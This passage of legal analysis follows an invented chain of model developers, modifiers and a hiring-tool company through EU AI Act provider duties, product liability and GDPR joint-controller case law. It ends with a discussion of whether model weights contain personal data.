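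F is unlikely to avoid the high-risk rules. A provider can exempt a listed system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that recruitment systems usually profile people in some way. Scoring applicants on their work history almost certainly counts as profiling.

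### Three more ways to become a provider

A high-risk system's provider is normally the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone else becomes the provider if they:

- put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modify a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk;
- change the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

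A recruitment agency that sold F's tool under its own brand would meet the first condition, although it could agree with F to divide the duties differently. Unlike the one-third test for modified models, none of the three conditions depends on how much computation anyone used, so a company could meet the third without changing the model's weights.

F is a provider either way, but it's unclear by which route. If E supplies only a model, F has built a new system and is its provider in the ordinary way. If E's hosted service is already a general-purpose AI system, F becomes a provider by changing that system's purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, takes the second view of a similar company, which licenses a general-purpose system and uses it to filter CVs. The route affects how much help E owes F.

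### What an earlier provider must hand over

When someone takes over as provider of a system under Article 25, the earlier provider loses that role but must cooperate with the new one. The European Union made this duty more specific in its July 2026 amendments. Where relevant, the earlier provider must now supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider technical access for testing.

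The earlier provider can refuse to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in E's terms of service might be enough, since the Act doesn't prescribe a form. CERRE wants guidance on where such a restriction should appear and whether the provider must back it up with technical safeguards. F might then be in breach of E's terms, but it would still be the provider of the hiring tool and would get less help from E.

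This duty applies only to earlier providers of *systems*. A, B, C and D published models, so F needs another rule to get anything from them.

### Which suppliers must help F?

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a part of it to make a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The July amendments added "AI model" to the list of things a third party might supply. They also made breaches of both duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

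*EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) had reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted both changes. The changes are easy to miss. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a guide for businesses by the law firm White & Case, lists nine key changes and mentions neither of them.

People who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence don't have to make such agreements, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model. A therefore can't rely on its open licence to avoid them, although that licence exempts it from giving documentation to downstream companies under Article 53. B, C and D are probably in the same position, because a fine-tuned or merged language model can usually still do many tasks. C could owe duties as the supplier of a general-purpose model even though it did too little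 to become that model's provider.

If B's training had left its model fit only for customer support, B might be exempt as the publisher of a component. But the amendments added "AI model" to the list of things covered and not to the list of things exempt, so F could argue that no model qualifies for the exemption.

It is less clear whether A "supplies" anything to F, since the two have never dealt with each other. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), another CERRE paper, compares two ways of organising the agreements. In one, the high-risk provider makes a separate agreement with every supplier, as the wording of Article 25(4) suggests, but this is impossible when the provider can't identify them all. In the other, which Schnurr prefers, the provider deals only with its direct suppliers, and each of them collects information from its own suppliers.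 Only a company with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would then have duties under Article 25(4).

Schnurr's approach would work well for a chain of commercial suppliers. In the invented chain, it reaches no further up than E, because E downloaded C's file from a public page and has no contract with C, except perhaps a licence in which C promises no help. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely does not address what happens further up the chain.

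The narrow reading also fits the text poorly. Lawmakers excluded general-purpose models from the open-source exemption, and that exclusion would achieve little if only direct contracts counted, because most people who download an open model never sign anything with its developer. Large suppliers would benefit from the narrow reading, and the series in which the paper appeared had support or input from CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft. Still, it's hard to see how A could negotiate with everyone who builds a product on a model derived from its own.

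| Party | Facts F needs | Must the party supply them? |
|---|---|---|
| A | What the original training data contained, and any tests for bias | Disputed: A isn't exempt, but has no contract with F |
| B and D | What their fine-tuning data contained, and how they checked it | Disputed, and F may not know who they are |
| C | Which models it merged, and any tests of the result | Disputed, and C may be anonymous |
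| E | How it quantised the model, when it changes the model, and its logs | Yes, by written agreement |

E is therefore the only party that clearly has to help, but it knows the least about the training. Its logs matter because F must keep records of how its tool operates. Schnurr points out that a provider using a model through a programming interface typically can't see the logs at the other end.

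F can make up for some of the missing facts by testing the rankings itself. But it can't learn from these tests how B collected its records or whether B checked them for bias, and the Act's data governance rules cover both.

Providers of high-risk systems developed without training a model need to check only the test data. F might claim this lighter rule because it trained nothing itself, but A, B and D all trained the model it relies on, and the wording seems open to either view. If F has to account for the training data and can't, its practical choice is to switch to a model whose developer will sign an agreement. The Act may therefore push companies like F towards commercial suppliers, even when an open model performs just as well.

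### When the model underneath changes

After launch, F must reassess its tool if it makes a substantial modification. A change is substantial if F didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects the tool's compliance or alters its intended purpose. F therefore has some control over which changes are substantial. For example, it could plan for E to update the model, provided that the gap between older and younger applicants' average scores stays below a stated limit. An update within that limit probably wouldn't be substantial.

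CERRE shows how hard other cases are with the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose staff for promotion, feeds in attendance data and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider. The paper leaves four smaller changes open:

- using the tool for every advertised job;
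- retraining it on the last 12 months of applications;
- adjusting the scoring weights and the cut-off for the shortlist;
- replacing the general-purpose model underneath with a newer version.

The last of these could happen without F's knowledge if E replaced C's model. F's agreement with E should therefore require E to give notice of any change and, preferably, to let F keep using the old version while it tests the new one.

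A general-purpose system such as E's service has not been assessed for a particular purpose, so there is no approved version to compare later ones with. The only test left is whether its purpose has changed. That test is easy to apply to F, which set out to build a hiring tool. It is much harder to apply when a company gives all its staff a general assistant and the personnel department starts using it to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates, without anyone deciding to deploy a high-risk system. CERRE worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. That is a fair concern, but a high threshold would leave some real screening of applicants outside the rules.

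Systems that feed into each other create a further difficulty. CERRE imagines a hospital with four systems from four vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment. One scores a patient's risk before surgery. A second uses that score to give advice on anaesthetics, and a third uses the same score to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. A fourth allocates beds based partly on the third's output.

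The first vendor then retrains its system on newer patients, as planned, and the score becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the alarm system's settings suited the old scores, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. The alarm system's vendor hasn't changed anything, and the first vendor's change was planned, so there may be no substantial modification to either system.

F's tool could cause the same problem. Suppose an employer's scheduling software offers an interview to everyone F's tool scores above 70. If E's new version lowers a typical older applicant's score from 72 to 69, that applicant no longer gets an interview, even though the scheduling software has not changed.

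CERRE suggests periodic reviews of whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. This would catch gradual drift in one company's system. The hospital would need something more, such as a duty on whoever connects the systems to test them together.

### Later dates, and guidance still to come

The July amendments postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in the Act, including F's system, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Article 25 is in the same part of the Act, so the duties to help F don't apply before 2 December 2027 either.

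If F launches its tool before December 2027, the rules will apply only once F significantly changes the tool's design. This gives F a reason to launch early and then leave the tool alone, even if a fairer model becomes available. A minor update wouldn't necessarily end the exemption, but the amendments don't define a significant change in design. The European Union requires systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

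The Commission has promised guidelines on the value chain and substantial modification. In June 2026, CERRE described them as still in development, and the Commission does not appear to have published them since. It published draft guidelines in May on which systems are high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, these cover interconnected systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That would help to classify the hospital's systems, but it doesn't establish which vendor must act when one system disrupts another. The AI Office may also draft voluntary contract terms for suppliers, so F would not have to write its own.

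### Who pays for a defective product?

An injured person can seek compensation under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), whereas fines under the AI Act don't compensate anyone. Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

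Under the reformed EU Product Liability Directive, software now counts as a product, including stand-alone programs, online services and AI systems (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). F is therefore the manufacturer of its hiring tool. It is less certain whether a bare file of weights is a product, because the directive names AI systems rather than models and excludes pure information. Weights probably count as software, since they determine what a program does, much as code does.

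The model inside F's tool is a component. If a defect in the component makes the whole tool defective, the component's maker can be liable as well as F, provided that F built the component in or agreed to its inclusion.

The directive also treats some modifiers as manufacturers. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, takes on the manufacturer's liability. Product safety law decides which changes are substantial if it has a threshold. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

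- it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee;
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

B could meet both conditions by fine-tuning A's model for an afternoon so that it complies with dangerous requests. B would then be liable as a manufacturer, even though its fine-tuning would fall far below the computation threshold for model providers. Hacker and Holweg propose aligning the two laws to remove this mismatch. However, B might argue that its change wasn't substantial because A had foreseen such fine-tuning, and a better risk assessment by A may make that argument easier.

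A modifier has a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This works for a mechanic who replaced a car's brakes when the steering later fails, but it is hard to apply to neural networks, because even a small modification can affect any answer, so no part of the model is clearly untouched. A court would probably have to look at behaviour instead. If the original model makes the same mistake on the same inputs, the modifier can argue that its training didn't cause the mistake. To show this, the modifier would need to have kept a copy of the original model and to know exactly which version it started from.

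A developer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model. A component maker can escape it by showing that the design of the surrounding product caused the defect. Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. This argument would work poorly for weakened refusals, because researchers have documented them repeatedly.

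If several parties are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them, and that party can then seek contributions from the rest under national law. A licence that disclaims all liability doesn't bind the injured person, but a contract can limit claims between businesses. For example, a manufacturer can't recover from a small company that supplied defective software if the manufacturer agreed to waive that right.

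The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading a model to a public repository isn't commercial in itself, so a hobbyist who merges models, as C may be, isn't liable under it. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial, and so does taking users' personal data in exchange, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a company like A that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services. If F builds excluded software into a product it sells, F, not the software's developer, is liable for the software's defects.

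### A rejected applicant's claim

Suppose a 58-year-old bookkeeper applies for a job in 2027 through F's tool, which ranks her 40th out of 200 applicants. The employer interviews the top ten. She later learns that the tool gives lower scores to people over 50.

Her claim fails if she has lost only the chance of a salary. The directive compensates people for death, personal injury (including medically recognised damage to mental health), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Under its recitals, purely economic loss and discrimination do not create liability by themselves. Her obvious remedy is an equality law claim against the employer, and that claim doesn't depend on who altered the model.

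Suppose instead that the rejection leads to depression, which a doctor diagnoses, and that treatment and time off work cost her €20,000. The directive covers this kind of damage. She still can't claim the salary of the job she didn't get, because that loss comes from the rejection, not the illness.

She must then show that the tool was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. F would answer that a biased ranking is unfair rather than unsafe. A court presumes a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage she suffered. But the AI Act's high-risk rules won't apply until December 2027, and it's doubtful that they are meant to prevent depression in rejected applicants.

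The directive does make it easier for her to get evidence. If she can present a plausible case, for instance with pairs of applications that differ only in age, the court can order F to disclose its own tests. If F refuses, the court presumes that the tool is defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove. She needs to show that a fair ranking would have put her in the top ten, or at least that this is likely. If it would only have moved her from 40th to 25th, she still wouldn't have had an interview, so the defect didn't cause her illness.

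If she gets that far, F is the easiest party to sue. The others would test their own models on the same pairs of applications. If the gap first appears in B's model, A has a good defence. If it is already in A's model, B can argue that its modification didn't affect it. E can make the same comparison using the files from before and after quantisation. All of them can also argue that the defect lies in F's design, because none of them offered a model for ranking job applicants and F chose to use one for that without correcting for age. That argument seems strong, so F would probably pay the €20,000 itself.

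## When does the GDPR treat several parties as joint controllers?

The rejected bookkeeper may have a stronger claim under the GDPR, which covers distress as well as financial loss and doesn't require a doctor's diagnosis. It applies to almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person, such as collecting, storing or publishing it. Lawyers call this "processing". Courts have spent years working out who is responsible under data protection law when several organisations contribute to the same processing, sometimes without a contract or any contact with each other.

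### Who decides, who assists and who pays

Under Article 4(7), a controller is whoever determines, alone or jointly with others, the purposes and means of processing personal data, that is, why and how the data is processed. The controller has most of the duties. It must have a legal basis for the processing, tell people about it, keep the data accurate and secure, and be able to prove that it complies.

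A processor, by contrast, handles data on a controller's behalf. If a dentist hires a payroll company to pay her staff, she is the controller and the company is her processor. Article 28 requires a contract that limits the company to her documented instructions. The company also needs her permission before it passes the work to another firm, and must delete or return the data when the work ends. It can still choose its own software. If it starts using the salary records to sell loans, it becomes a controller for that use.

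Under Article 26, two or more parties are joint controllers when they determine the purposes and means of processing together. They must agree openly on who does what, especially on who informs people and who answers their requests, and must make the main points of the agreement available. Whatever they agree, a person can exercise their rights against any of them. Parties can be joint controllers even if they have never made such an agreement, in which case they are in breach of Article 26.

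Under Article 82, each party responsible for damage from the same processing is liable to the injured person for all of it, as with defective products. Suppose a shop and an advertising network unlawfully share a customer's data and cause €900 of damage, for which the shop is one-third to blame. The customer can claim the full €900 from the shop, which can then recover €600 from the network. If the network has gone bankrupt, the shop bears the loss. A party avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Processors are liable only if they broke their own duties or departed from the controller's lawful instructions.

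A company therefore has a lot to lose from being a joint controller, and the wording of Article 4(7) does little to help it predict whether it is one. Most of the detail comes from five judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The court decided the first three under the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive that defined a controller in practically the same way, and it still relies on them.

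### Facebook fan pages

The CJEU's *Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz Schleswig-Holstein v Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein GmbH* (2018) arose after a regional data protection authority ordered Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company, to deactivate its Facebook fan page. The authority objected that neither the company nor Facebook told visitors that Facebook was using cookies to collect data about them. Wirtschaftsakademie received only anonymous statistics about its visitors and argued that Facebook alone was responsible for the cookies.

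The court held that Wirtschaftsakademie and Facebook were both responsible. Wirtschaftsakademie had enabled Facebook to place cookies on visitors' devices by creating the page, even if those visitors had no Facebook account. It could also use Facebook's filters to choose which characteristics of its audience the statistics covered, and it used the statistics to promote its activities. Merely having a Facebook account would not have made it responsible.

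Two principles from this case recur in all the later ones. A party can be a joint controller without having access to the personal data, and joint controllers don't have to share responsibility equally. They may be involved at different stages and to different degrees, so a court has to assess each one's responsibility from the circumstances.

IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, said early on that the judgment could support a strong argument for treating companies that target advertisements as joint controllers. It later appealed in court against a decision that it was itself a joint controller.

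### Notes from door-to-door preaching

The CJEU's *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018), decided five weeks later, concerned notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland made about the people they visited. Preachers wrote down names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances as a memory aid for later visits, without the residents' knowledge or consent. In 2013, Finland's Data Protection Board prohibited the religious community from collecting this data unless it met the legal requirements. The community replied that it didn't require anyone to take notes, never saw them, and didn't know which preachers had made them.

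The court decided that the community could nevertheless be a controller jointly with its preachers. It "organised, coordinated and encouraged" the preaching, for instance by drawing maps that allocated areas to preachers, and it knew in general terms that they were collecting data. The notes also served the community's aim of spreading its faith. The court concluded, in a test it still uses, that someone who influences processing for their own purposes, and thereby helps to determine its purposes and means, can be a controller even without giving written instructions.

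The preachers decided for themselves whether to take notes, what to write in them and how to use them, so the community's influence was rather indirect. This is probably the furthest the court has gone in finding joint control by a party with no technical role in the processing. But the community had an organised relationship with its preachers, which a company doesn't have with strangers who use its product.

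### An embedded Like button

*Fashion ID* (2019) established the main limit on joint control. Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop, put Facebook's Like button on its website. According to 5RB, a barristers' chambers, when anyone opened a page, the button made their browser send their IP address and browser details to Facebook. This happened whether or not the visitor clicked the button or had a Facebook account. A consumer organisation sued Fashion ID to stop the transfers.

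According to 5RB's *Fashion ID GmbH & Co KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV*, Fashion ID had exercised "decisive influence" over the collection and transmission, because neither would have happened without the button. Fashion ID also had its own purpose, since Facebook made the shop's products more visible on its network when a visitor clicked. The CJEU regarded Facebook's use of the data as what Fashion ID gave in return for that benefit. The transmission served both companies' economic interests, although they wanted different things from it.

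The court then divided the processing into separate operations. Fashion ID was a joint controller for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, but not for anything Facebook did with the data afterwards, because the shop had no say in that. It had to inform visitors and, where the law required consent, obtain it before sending the data, but both duties covered only the collection and transmission.

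This division of work is sensible because the shop is in the best position to warn visitors, whose data leaves their browsers as soon as the page loads. But it also means that a party can start a flow of data without being responsible, as a controller, for the most intrusive processing that follows.

### A standard for recording consent

In *Wirtschaftsakademie* and *Fashion ID*, the party in dispute ran a page that people visited. In *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), the CJEU applied the same tests to an organisation that had written a standard for others to follow. IAB Europe's Transparency and Consent Framework records which uses of their data a person has accepted on a website's consent banner. The website stores these choices as a coded string and shares it with data brokers and advertising platforms, which bid to show that person an advertisement.

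The Belgian data protection authority decided in 2022 that the string was personal data. According to IAB Europe, the authority also found the association to be a joint controller both for the processing of the strings and for the later processing that companies carried out based on the recorded preferences.

The court agreed that the string was personal data, because someone could combine it with an identifier such as an IP address to profile and identify a user. It also accepted that, subject to checks by the Belgian courts, IAB Europe could be a joint controller for recording the preferences, even though it had no direct access to the data. The association's rules set out how its members had to generate, store and share the strings, and it could exclude members that broke them.

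However, according to DataGuidance, a legal news service, the court held that IAB Europe is a controller for later processing only if someone can establish that it also influenced the purposes and means of that processing. Publishing a standard therefore doesn't automatically make its author responsible for everything people do with the results. But this standard was designed to make a later use possible, and the court left the national courts to decide whether that amounts to influence.

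### An advertisement placed by a stranger

The most recent case is also the most controversial. On 1 August 2018, an unidentified person posted an advertisement on the Romanian marketplace publi24.ro that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, which owns the site, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it, and the copies stayed online. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, according to the CJEU's press release *Data protection* (2025). A second court overturned the award on the grounds that Russmedia was merely a host.

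In the CJEU's *X mod Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025), the court agreed that the advertiser had mainly determined the purposes and means. But it held that Russmedia was a controller as well, jointly with the advertiser, for the act of publication. Its reasoning had two parts:

- **Purposes.** Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial ends, beyond simply providing a service to the advertiser. Its terms allowed it to copy, alter, translate and distribute the content, pass it to partners, and delete it without giving a reason.
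- **Means.** It supplied the marketplace. An operator that also decides how advertisements look, how long they run, and how the site classifies them has a decisive influence on how widely the data spreads.

The court considered it irrelevant that Russmedia hadn't shared the advertiser's malicious aim. It was enough that Russmedia wanted to publish the advertisement and profit from it. By accepting anonymous advertisements, the company had also made it easier to publish someone's data without their consent.

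As a joint controller, a marketplace like this must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as data about health or sex life, before publishing them. It must check whether the advertiser is the person the data is about. If not, it must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show that the person has explicitly consented or that another exception applies. It must also take suitable security measures to prevent other sites from copying such advertisements. It can't rely on the EU's older protection for companies that host other people's content.

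If the Romanian courts restore the award under Article 82, Russmedia will owe the woman the full €7,000, even though the advertiser, who has disappeared, was much more to blame. Russmedia could in principle recover most of the money from the advertiser, but only if it can find them.

Commentators disagree about how many companies the judgment affects. *The Russmedia ruling of the ECJ*, a commentary on the German technology site heise online, warns that the argument could make any host responsible. Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* calls the factors the court relied on "hardly unique" to Russmedia's site. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) says the ruling can be read broadly or narrowly.

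The narrow reading has some support in the text, because the court required a purpose beyond the service to the advertiser. A company that stores files for a monthly fee and does nothing else with them may have no such purpose. But many free platforms make money from what their users upload and reserve similarly wide rights in their terms, so even the narrow reading would cover a lot of them.

### When do separate decisions become joint?

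Russmedia and the advertiser never made a decision together. But the court repeated a principle from an earlier case that joint control can come from either a common decision or *converging* decisions, which complement each other and noticeably affect the purposes and means of the processing. The advertiser decided to post, Russmedia had decided to run a marketplace on certain terms, and the publication depended on both decisions.

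In its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2020), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explains how to recognise converging decisions. An important criterion, though not the only one, is that the processing would not have been possible without both parties, in the sense that their contributions are "inextricably linked". Each party must also help to determine both the purposes and the means. Their purposes can differ if they are closely linked or complementary, as when Fashion ID sought publicity and Facebook sought data.

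Companies do not become joint controllers merely by passing data along a chain. In one of the Board's examples, a travel agency sends a customer's details to an airline and a hotel to book a holiday. Each company uses the details for its own bookings, so the three are separate controllers. If they then build a shared booking platform and agree on which data it stores and who can see it, they become joint controllers for the platform. They remain separate controllers for whatever each does outside it.

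A company that is paid to process data, and has no purpose of its own for that data, is a processor, not a controller. A processor can also make some technical decisions without becoming a controller. The European Data Protection Board distinguishes "essential" means, such as which data to use, whose data it is, and how long to use it, from "non-essential" means, such as the choice of hardware or detailed security measures.

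The Board's criterion, that the processing would be impossible without both parties, fits some of the cases better than others. Without the Facebook button, visitors' browsers would have sent nothing to Facebook from Fashion ID's pages. But a Jehovah's Witness could have gone from door to door taking notes without any help from the community, so the court probably wouldn't have found joint control there if it had required the criterion to be met. The guidelines don't bind the court, and where they differ from its judgments, the judgments prevail.

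### Is everyone a joint controller?

The main objection to these cases is that they make so many parties responsible that nobody effectively is. As early as July 2018, *Door-to-door Preaching and Classification as a Data Controller*, from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, described an "Oprah effect" in which everyone who touches data becomes a controller. It found the court's comments more nuanced, however. Michal Bobek, the advocate general (an independent adviser to the court) in *Fashion ID*, asked whether internet and electricity companies would also be joint controllers, since they too make the processing possible. He feared that the party really in control would hide behind the others.

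*Controllers, processors and everyone in between*, an analysis by the law firm Bristows, makes a similar criticism of the guidelines. It concludes that, under them, companies that work with the same data but make separate decisions about it will almost always be joint controllers.

The parties also often have very unequal power. Wirtschaftsakademie couldn't change how Facebook used cookies. It could only accept Facebook's terms or close its page. In *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020) asked the Board to clarify how much influence technology providers have over purposes and means when power is clearly imbalanced. Without that clarification, a small customer may have duties that only its supplier can perform.

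The usual reply is that *Fashion ID* reduces the problem by restricting responsibility to particular operations. Bobek himself proposed this limit, as EUbusiness reported, and the court adopted it. Under this limit, an electricity company isn't a controller for any operation, because it doesn't help decide why or how anyone collects data, and a shop with a Like button is a controller for only two operations. IAB Europe benefited from the same limit five years later.

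This reply is convincing about how far responsibility extends along a chain, but less so about how many parties can share a single operation. The only operation in dispute in *Russmedia* was the publication, and the limit did not reduce the site's duties. The site must even guard against later copying by strangers. The court based this duty on the site's own security obligations, not on control over the copiers, so it is formally consistent with *Fashion ID*. In practice, though, Russmedia has to plan for later operations that it doesn't determine.

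The fear that nobody will be responsible also seems exaggerated for compensation. The injured person can recover everything from whichever party they choose to sue, so an extra joint controller can only help them. Prevention is more of a worry, because each party can assume that another has asked for consent or checked the data. Article 26 is supposed to solve this by making the parties agree on who does what, but they can do that only if they know about each other. Russmedia could not make an agreement with an anonymous advertiser. Because a marketplace has a duty to check who is placing a sensitive advertisement, it should at least know whom it needs an agreement with.

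## Who answers for personal data in a model that has been passed on?

B has customer-support records and a file of weights that it made with them. The GDPR clearly covers the records, but it covers the weights only if they also contain personal data. If the weights do contain personal data, C and E are also processing that data whenever they merge, store or publish a model derived from B's, even though neither has seen a support record. Otherwise, B's customers have no rights over the weights against anyone in the chain.

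### Do weights contain personal data?

If B's model has memorised a telephone number, nobody can find it by searching the weight file, because the number exists only as a tendency to produce those digits after certain words. The most important guidance on whether this counts as personal data is the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which Ireland's data protection authority requested.

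The Board (EDPB) concluded that training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so authorities have to judge each model separately. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one that a developer fine-tunes on recordings of a person to imitate their voice. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these are insignificantly likely for every person in the training data:

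- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model;
- someone obtains it by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

Authorities must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given its cost, the time it takes and the available technology. The same model may therefore pass when only a company's own staff can use it but fail once it is public, because an unknown number of people can then attack it with unknown methods.

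This test is hard to meet with open weights. B can't rely on a filter that blocks telephone numbers in answers, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. B can test the model against known attacks, but good results are evidence only about those attacks. If B's documents don't convince the authority that the model is anonymous, the authority can find B in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance.

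Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a discussion paper in July 2024. It argued that language models don't store personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only mathematical relationships between them. On this view, merely storing a model isn't processing personal data, and people have rights only over an AI system's inputs and outputs.

The Hamburg authority was right about how models store information, but information stored that way can still be personal data. A digital photograph is also a table of numbers, and it is personal data if software can turn it back into a recognisable face. EDPB guidance makes a similar point about information in machine-readable formats. The Hamburg view is more persuasive for someone mentioned once in A's 15 trillion tokens, because it is quite likely that nobody could ever extract their details.

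The EU's Court of Justice has since made anonymity depend partly on who holds the data. Its 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB* concerned coded comments that an EU body had passed to a consultancy without the key that would identify who wrote them. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, the same dataset can now be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. The EDPB adopted this approach in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), and the consultation on the draft closed on 30 October. The final version will replace the 2014 opinion on anonymisation that Opinion 28/2024 tells authorities to use.

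This could help C and E with some of B's data. If their models produce a customer's order number, it may be anonymous for them because, unlike B, they can't look it up in B's records. It wouldn't help them with a full name followed by a telephone number, which identifies someone to anybody.

The draft guidelines also recommend reassessing anonymised data periodically because re-identification methods improve, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026). B could reassess its model every year, but if the model failed in the third year, B couldn't recall the copies that others had already downloaded.

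### When the training was unlawful

Suppose B had no legal basis for training on its support records. The Board's Opinion considers how this affects later use of the model in three scenarios.

In the first case, the same controller, B, keeps using the model, which still contains the data. If the authority orders B to delete the data, B can't keep processing it inside the model. Without such an order, the effect of the unlawful training depends on the circumstances. B might rely on legitimate interest, a legal basis that doesn't need consent. The processing must be necessary, and B's interest must outweigh the harm to the people concerned. The unlawful training would count against B when the authority weighs those interests.

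The second scenario covers a different controller, such as C or E. The authority examines each party's processing separately, so C isn't automatically in breach because B was. But C has to show that it made an appropriate check before using the model.

In the third case, B anonymises the model before anyone uses it. The GDPR then doesn't apply to running the model, and B's earlier breach doesn't affect later users, although the authority can still punish B for it. F's customers would still have to handle job applications lawfully, because those are new personal data. B can't get this result just by claiming the model is anonymous.

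The authority can fine a developer, temporarily restrict its processing, or order it to erase part of a dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. It may consider whether retraining would solve the problem instead.

The recipient should check where the data came from, including whether it came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found that the developer broke the law. How thorough this check must be depends on the risk to the people whose data was used for training. Providers of high-risk AI systems must declare that their systems comply with data protection law, and an authority can take that declaration into account but doesn't have to accept it as proof.

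If B's model card mentioned support records, C could ask B what legal basis it had for using them, or choose a different model. But many modifiers disclose nothing about their data, and the EDPB doesn't specify what a recipient should do in that case. E is in a weaker position than C because it sees only C's card, so it could check honestly and still miss a problem two steps back. Looking for an official finding against the developer won't help much either, since authorities can't have examined more than a tiny share of the 3 million models on Hugging Face.

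The Opinion's scenarios also don't quite fit a chain of modifiers. In them, one party develops a model and perhaps another deploys it, whereas B receives a finished model and develops it further. The obvious solution is to apply the second scenario again at each handover, from A to B, from B to C and from C to E.

### Fine-tuning for yourself or for a customer

Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) looked more closely at who is responsible for fine-tuning when it spent three months advising Eggsplain, a Swedish company that sells servers and runs an app store for AI applications built on other companies' models. In the resulting *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (2026), IMY decided that a supplier's role depends on what it does with personal data and for whose purposes, not on what kind of service it sells.

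| What the supplier does | Its usual role in that work |
|---|---|
| Distributes an application without fine-tuning it or handling the customer's data | None |
| Fine-tunes a model on its own initiative, to offer it to many customers | Controller |
| Fine-tunes a model for one customer, on that customer's instructions | Processor, with the customer as controller |
| Decides together with the customer why and how to use the data | Joint controller with the customer |

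When a supplier works on a customer's instructions, the customer sets the purpose, selects or supplies the data, and decides what the model should be good at. If the two later agree to develop the customer's model into a wider product, that is separate processing, and they may be joint controllers for it. According to IMY, working together or sharing a commercial interest isn't enough to make them joint controllers.

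One supplier can have several roles at once. The Swedish law firm Fylgia warns in *Who is responsible for personal data when an AI model is fine-tuned?* (2026) that a standard contract may be inadequate if it calls the supplier a processor for everything it does.

The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch found no surprises in the Swedish report, noted that the report doesn't discuss legal bases or people's rights over their data, and doubted whether such precise distinctions are workable. That doubt seems fair, since a supplier that fine-tunes a model for one customer usually learns something it can use for the next. But the larger gap for the invented chain is that the supplier and customer always know each other in the report's scenarios.

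France's data protection authority, CNIL, agrees that a company that fine-tunes a pre-trained model for its own purpose, using a dataset it assembled itself, is a controller. But CNIL counts hardware, software and security among the "essential" means of processing, whereas the Board and the Swedish authority usually let a processor choose the hardware and software. Taken literally, CNIL's list could make a supplier that picks its own training software a controller in France and a processor in Sweden. CNIL probably doesn't intend that, because almost every processor chooses its own software.

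CNIL also has a rule for people who publish datasets. If publication and reuse are independent activities, the publisher is responsible for the publication and whoever reuses the data is responsible for the reuse. The publisher can set conditions on reuse but isn't in principle responsible for it. CNIL wrote this about datasets rather than weights, but the same reasoning could apply to A.

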